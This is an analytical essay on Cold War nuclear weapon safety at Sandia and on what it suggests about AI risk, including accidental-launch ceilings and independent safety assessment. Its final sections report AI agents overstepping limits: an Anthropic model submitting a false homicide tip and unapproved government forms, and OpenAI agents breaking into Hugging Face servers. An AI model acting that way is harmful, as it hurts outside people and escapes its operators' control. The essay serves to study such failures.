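So they put their concerns on the record in the Fowler letter, which went to Graves on 15 November 1974. It called for the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon over the following decade and to replace four more with new designs. It recommended that, until then, the secretary of defense should know the risks and aircraft should stand alert with these weapons only on missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

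Graves came to Sandia with Cotter, who had left the laboratory and now held Walske's old post at the Pentagon. Spray showed them weapon parts that had been burned and crushed, in what became known as the burned-board briefing. Both men reacted so angrily, Stevens writes, that their comments "defied reason". According to the National Security Archive, they took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. Sandia kept giving it, and by 1990 some 5,000 people had seen it.

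The letter's main result was a joint study of the whole stockpile, which the Military Liaison Committee approved in May 1975. For the study, Spray and his colleague Jay Grear developed a common method of rating how each weapon's hardware would respond to different accidents and how likely and severe those accidents were. Besides the B53, the "time urgent" weapons were the B28 bomb, the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket.

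The Defense Department agreed in principle in 1979, but modifications did not begin until 1984. A presidential task group later called it "distressing" that this had taken eleven years from the discovery of the technical means. Drell and colleagues told the House Armed Services Committee that only 52% of the stockpile had the new system in 1990. The other weapons did not meet the 1968 criteria and were waiting for retirement or modernisation.

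### The W69 on the alert bombers

They worried most about the W69, the warhead of the short-range attack missile (SRAM) that B-52s carried on alert. A fire could start while crews ran up their engines during a drill, or another aircraft could crash into a loaded bomber near the runway. Either accident might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Engineers had been raising these concerns since 1974.

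In February 1988 Peurifoy, now a vice president, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of weapons programmes at the Energy Department, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work. Peurifoy offered to brief the Nuclear Weapons Council, a senior body shared by the Energy and Defense departments, but got no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, then raised the matter with the Energy Department's under secretary, who agreed that it was serious and referred him to Wade. Wade exchanged letters with his Pentagon counterpart, Robert Barker, and Stevens calls this exchange "evasive actions". Shortly before leaving in 1989, Welber signed a last warning. It had been drafted for the under secretary, but Welber wanted to stay on good terms with Wade, so he softened it and sent it to Wade instead. He got no reply.

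Senator John Glenn broke the deadlock in April 1989, when he spent half a day at Sandia during a trip to New Mexico to support a colleague's re-election. After hearing Peurifoy, Glenn asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and offered to raise it with him. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had led a critical review of weapon safety the year before, then briefed Watkins and the defense secretary, Dick Cheney. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's superior refused to approve the trip, but Narath, who had opposed the refit in 1974 and was now Sandia's president, eventually allowed it.

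The missiles still stayed on the bombers. In the spring of 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned, and on 25 May the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the SRAM on alert. In June Cheney ordered the missiles temporarily removed from the aircraft, and Congress set up the Drell panel. That December Cheney made the removal permanent in peacetime.

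Stevens is a partisan witness. He worked as a consultant to Peurifoy during these years, calls the episode his own story, and does not quote Wade's or Barker's reasons. But in July 1990 a joint study by the two departments supported his main point by finding the weapon's safety inadequate. Barker had insisted that the study estimate specific probabilities, although Sandia's safety specialists thought the hardware too unpredictable for that.

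### Why the military waited

The military had reasons for delay. SAC kept bombers on alert so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground, and a bomb being refitted could not help deter an attack. A refit also cost money that could go towards a new weapon with better safety built in. Waiting made sense if the new weapon arrived soon, but the services kept many old weapons while they waited.

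The cost depended on the change. Drell and colleagues told the House Armed Services Committee that the system of strong and weak links was "relatively simple and inexpensive". Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to detonate in a crash or a fire, but it contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the conventional kind, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes heavier. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against replacing the explosive than against refitting the electrical system, which mattered most for preventing accidental arming.

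Official policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", a phrase that first appeared in a 1960 directive and that both sides could use. Stevens reports that people read it as favouring safety. Drell and colleagues thought that in practice military requirements had come first. They wanted the House Armed Services Committee to have the burden of proof reversed, so that a weapon had to be shown to be safe before deployment and a lack of evidence that it was unsafe was no longer enough. Officials could then no longer have relied on the argument that no weapon had yet detonated by accident.

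MacKenzie's certainty trough helps explain why that argument persuaded so many people. Users saw the reassuring final figure, while Spray's engineers had seen the charred boards. Wellerstein observes the same confidence today among people who once handled nuclear weapons, or who know about one-point safety but not about the ways a circuit can fail. On this view, the burned-board briefing was sensible because it showed users the evidence behind the designers' doubts.

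But the trough cannot account for everyone. Cotter had come from Sandia, and Cook and Narath were still running parts of it when they blocked the refit, so they were close enough to the technology to know better. Their stated reasons were the laboratory's reputation and budget, and knowing more about charred plastic would not have changed those reasons.

By the mid-1990s the laboratories' interests had reversed. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper for Tri-Valley CAREs, a group critical of the weapons programme, Mello (1995) argued that the laboratories were using safety to justify their funding now that the Cold War was over and they had few new weapons to design. He considered accidental firing of the circuits a solved problem, since the weapons that lacked strong and weak links were being retired. Arms reductions and the end of bomber alert had removed much of the remaining danger. He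 thought spending more on safer designs would bring tiny benefits, and he wanted "an optimum, not a maximum". The Pentagon had already decided that insensitive explosive for one submarine warhead, the W88, was not worth its cost of more than $3 billion.

Mello supports this partly with officials' testimony that the stockpile was safe. That is weak evidence, because their predecessors had long said the same about weapons that failed the 1968 criteria. His better evidence is that by 1995 the weapons due to remain in service had the protection Peurifoy had asked for in 1974, and far fewer of them were sitting on aircraft. That makes a strong case against expensive redesign. But "solved" is still too strong a word, because Sandia can only assert that the risk is one in a million, as Brewer acknowledged 23 years later.

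## What do writers on AI risk take from the book, and does the comparison hold?

Writers on AI risk have used Schlosser's book mainly to show how governments and laboratories treat a technology whose worst accident has not happened yet. The comparison with AI is fairly good for institutions but much weaker for engineering, because Sandia's methods depend on knowing exactly which physical event to prevent.

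### Lessons about institutions

One early use of the book was in an online discussion of whether elites would handle the creation of advanced AI well, where a participant posted long extracts with almost no comment. The extracts include Peurifoy's conclusion, after reading the accident reports, that "we are living on borrowed time", and several pages on drug use among the people who guarded and operated the weapons. They also cover Project Crescent, a Sandia study of a "supersafe" bomb that would survive any conceivable accident without detonating. The bomb would have weighed three to four times as much as most hydrogen bombs, so each B-52 could have carried fewer, and nobody built it.

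A selection of extracts cannot show how often elites handle danger badly, and Project Crescent is not a clear case of it, since a safety feature that triples a bomb's weight may not be worth having. It is more troubling that the Air Force warmed to the idea because a supersafe bomb might let SAC justify resuming airborne alert, the flights of armed bombers that had ended after the Thule crash.

Another reader, whose notes cover both the book and Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), a study of how states use threats, took a more mixed view. They found the gambles of the Cold War frightening and noted that hierarchies often hid how poorly the weapons were protected. But the United States also spent billions on security and installed codes in hundreds of silos, even though such measures could make the arsenal less ready. Officials took their worries about airborne alert to the president.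 The reader considered these efforts slow and partly driven by accidents, but still more substantial than current investment in securing AI.

Their author also thinks that one-point safety and the strong and weak links probably prevented some accidental nuclear explosions, and suspects that the most important technical work on AI will be just as obscure. The evidence for one-point safety is stronger. At Palomares, Spain, in 1966, as at Thule, high explosive went off in hydrogen bombs without a nuclear yield. The first bombs with the new links entered the stockpile only in 1976, and the only later accident on the official list, at Damascus, involved a warhead of an older design. The links may have made the weapons much safer, but no publicly known accident shows them preventing a detonation.

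The notes also credit journalists and written warnings that would have left a superior to blame if something had gone wrong. Peurifoy said the Fowler letter destroyed "plausible deniability". Yet SAC kept the W69 on alert for more than fifteen years after the letter. The press report shortly before Cheney's order may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the laboratory directors' testimony.

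The most detailed of these readings is a case study of Peurifoy's campaign, written about catastrophic risk in general. Its author spent a few weeks on the research, interviewed Moe, Spray and Peurifoy's widow, Barbara, and otherwise relied heavily on Schlosser and Stevens. The author is neither a historian nor a weapons expert and has fairly low confidence in the conclusions, because most of the participants are dead and many records are still secret.

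Peurifoy had the most success with new weapons, because he could refuse to sign their release until they had the links. By his account, the Air Force accepted the new devices as long as they required no changes to aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money. Refitting weapons already in service was much harder, and for that he needed allies like Moe and Glenn, whose careers did not depend on Sandia or the Pentagon. Moe thought the campaign had to reach "the right person who'd be feeling the heat", who turned out to be Watkins.

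The case study's author wonders whether Peurifoy could have reached such a person sooner. Moe, who had worked on weapons issues at the White House in the early 1970s, did not recall anyone from Sandia raising the problem with him then. Peurifoy told Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver. The biologist Matthew Meselson began campaigning against biological weapons in the early 1960s, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969. But Meselson was a Harvard professor who knew Henry Kissinger, and the military had never much wanted those weapons.

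The case study attributes much of the campaign's eventual success to persistence. That is plausible, but one success cannot show how often persistence works. By 1990 the Cold War was ending and few of the old weapons were left, so the Pentagon gave up much less by agreeing than it would have in 1974.

Schlosser does not appear to have applied the book to AI himself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Interview with Eric Schlosser on the Risks of Hair-Trigger Alert* introduces the book as an example of how things go wrong in all complex systems that combine technology and people. The organisation's conclusion, however, concerns nuclear policy. It wanted the United States to stop keeping land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes.

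### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

A narrower debate concerns AI in nuclear command systems, which detect an attack, inform the president and transmit a launch order. The always/never requirement applies directly here, since the event to prevent is still an unintended nuclear strike. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025) welcomes this but thinks it leaves out a harder problem. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its launch procedures. But he expects AI to spread through the surrounding intelligence and planning systems, where it could shape leaders' information without their knowledge and give them false confidence in it.

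Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that a promise of human control is not enough and that states should also agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch. They suggest keeping it below one in ten million a year, whatever mix of people, AI and older equipment a state uses. They base this approach on civil nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

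The Walske criteria also set a maximum probability without specifying how to achieve it, but they apply only to a single weapon that has received no arming signal. The proposed ceiling covers a whole command system, including its officers, so it counts a strike that a president orders because of false information. In such a strike, a warhead that met Walske's limits would still detonate over its target, because every signal it received would be genuine.

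The proposal specifies a time period, which the old one-in-a-million requirements often did not. The total risk still depends on how many states the proposal covers. If nine nuclear-armed states each just met the ceiling, their combined risk would be about one in a million a year.

Saltini and Pan would estimate the risk with event trees, which trace how one failure can lead to another. In their example, an AI system invents threat data. Automatic checks may catch the error, or officers may catch it by going back to the original warning data. If both fail, the false data lead to a recommendation to strike. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such data appear once a year, that the automatic checks miss one case in a thousand, and that officers miss one in a hundred of the rest:

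1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = one in 100,000 a year

That is a hundred times the ceiling, and the true figure could be higher. Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially under pressure. Officers who know that the data have passed the automatic checks might miss one case in ten, which would raise the risk to one in 10,000. The calculation fails because the safeguards are not independent, which is also why the Joint Chiefs' confidence in "four separate control mechanisms" was misplaced.

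Sandia's engineers distrusted calculations like this even for circuits, and a command system that includes people is harder to model. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but it would not allow anyone to show that they had kept the risk below a set limit.

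An international agreement would also need verification. Lin (2025) thinks this requirement will probably prevent any agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems, even with highly intrusive inspections. A ceiling would be particularly hard to verify, since inspectors would have to check a rival's probability estimates as well as its equipment.

### Where the comparison holds

Readiness competes with safety in both fields. An AI system that stops too readily fails the "always" half of the requirement, as a dud weapon does, while one that carries on when it should stop fails the "never" half. Shanahan expects "never" to be the harder half for AI agents, systems that act on their own across networks. He thinks enforcing limits on what they may do will be far more difficult than directing them to a task. Sandia's engineers had also found a weapon's reliability much easier to test than its safety.

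No feasible number of trials could show that an AI system's risk is as low as one in a million either. AI developers are in a worse position than Sandia because they keep changing their systems, while a strong link stays the same for decades. Tests of one version of an AI system may not apply to the next. The conditions a system might face are also harder to list. A bomb may be burned, dropped, flooded or struck by lightning, but people can ask a general-purpose AI system to do almost anything.

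MacKenzie's certainty trough fits AI less well. Leaders who trust an intelligence assessment without knowing how AI contributed to it are much like the Air Force commanders. But Sandia and the Air Force were at least separate organisations, whereas an AI company often builds, tests and operates the same system. Its people with doubts and its people with reasons to be confident may share a budget and a boss, as Peurifoy did with Cook and Narath in 1974.

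This makes independent assessment more important. In a 2014 conference paper, Brewer offered Sandia's approach to other fields where failure would have severe consequences, and the organisational part needs little adaptation. Sandia keeps even its assessors' performance appraisals separate from the designers', partly to avoid what Brewer calls the "my baby" issue, designers' attachment to their own work. Spray, who had no authority over the designers and did not want any, recalled that they listened to his group more carefully because it was independent.

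Peurifoy had authority over new weapon designs, and an AI company could give someone similar authority over new models. That person would use it more often than Peurifoy could, because new models appear much more often than new bombs. A safety official who could only advise would be closer to Peurifoy's position on the old weapons, where he waited sixteen years for action.

### Where it breaks down

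The engineering is much harder to transfer to AI. Brewer starts from two unsafe states, an unintended nuclear detonation and the dispersal of nuclear material. Designers take the simplest set of parts that could produce either one, the high explosive around the fissile material, and ask what kinds of energy could set it off. Then they add one component at a time and ask again, until they have covered the whole weapon. A general-purpose AI system has no comparable set of parts to start from. The harm might be a false report, a break-in or bad medical advice, and the ability to fill in a web form can be useful on one site and harmful on another.

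A bomb is also safe as long as it does nothing. Sandia prefers passive protection, such as a barrier already in place that does not have to act in an accident. An AI system that does nothing is safe too, but useless. Once someone has ordered the weapon's use, the allowed probability of a premature detonation is much higher, one in a thousand for a bomb and one in 10,000 for a warhead, until the weapon arms near its target. An AI agent at work is nearly always in the position of a weapon after that order, because it is carrying out an instruction someone gave.

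AI systems also have nothing like the signal that opens a strong link. They usually take instructions in ordinary language, and much of the material they process is in ordinary language too.

Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes the catastrophic risks of using nuclear weapons as certain and comparatively well understood, and those of AI as uncertain, changing and spread more widely across military and civilian life. This is a fair description of the present. But people were late to understand the risk of accidental detonation, and AI may be closer to the stage that weapon safety had reached in the 1970s than to the stage it has reached today.

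Sandia's methods may work better on the equipment around an AI system than on the system itself. If the danger is one definable act, such as transmitting a launch order, engineers can isolate the equipment that performs it, whatever the AI recommends. Lin's criteria for a lower-risk application likewise include that people have time to review the output and can isolate the system if it fails. This approach helps with a specific use, but not with a general-purpose agent whose possible harms nobody has listed.

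The notes on Schlosser and Schelling raise a different doubt, about the 80 years without a nuclear war. Their author would have expected disaster from the state of the weapons alone, and concludes that a situation can look very brittle without being doomed. But the author is unsure how far this applies to AI, because AI would be a new intelligent species rather than another weapon in human hands. The record is weak evidence even about nuclear risk. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been constant, 80 years without one would rule out only a risk above about 4% a year, at 95% confidence.

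### Who hears about an accident

Carlson had struggled to get accident data from the armed services. In his 1959 survey, he recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel to report all accidents and incidents to the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the weapon designers. The National Security Archive could not establish whether or when the department did so. Schlosser writes that the services reported accidents poorly until 1959 and then reported about 130 a year, so reporting improved, at least until they stopped telling Sandia about every accident.

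Two events of October 2026 are unrelated to the book but raise the same question of who learns about a failure, and when. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

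CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip. Two days later the company published its own account and called the impact of its models' unintended actions minimal. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In a statement quoted by Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

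In Carlson's time the military knew about the accidents, but the weapon designers often did not. Here the developer was running the system, and the outsiders it had affected were not told. Carlson's channel would not have reached them. His insistence on reporting *all* incidents is still relevant, because it prevents anyone from deciding that a small one is not worth reporting. But a report can be late because nobody noticed the incident or because somebody noticed and waited, and a reporting rule fixes only the second problem.

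The other event was OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported the dismissals and said that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. A week later OpenAI stated that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that it had dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

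The researchers dispute this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three fear the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

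OpenAI has not given details of what the researchers did, so we can't tell from the public statements who is right. The company did open a channel to an outside investigator, which Carlson could not be sure of getting. But his channel would have run between two government bodies cleared to handle secrets, whereas METR is a private organisation and OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect some of its information. An evaluator in that position depends on the company's employees knowing in advance what they may share, because cautious employees will share less if they could lose their jobs for guessing wrong.
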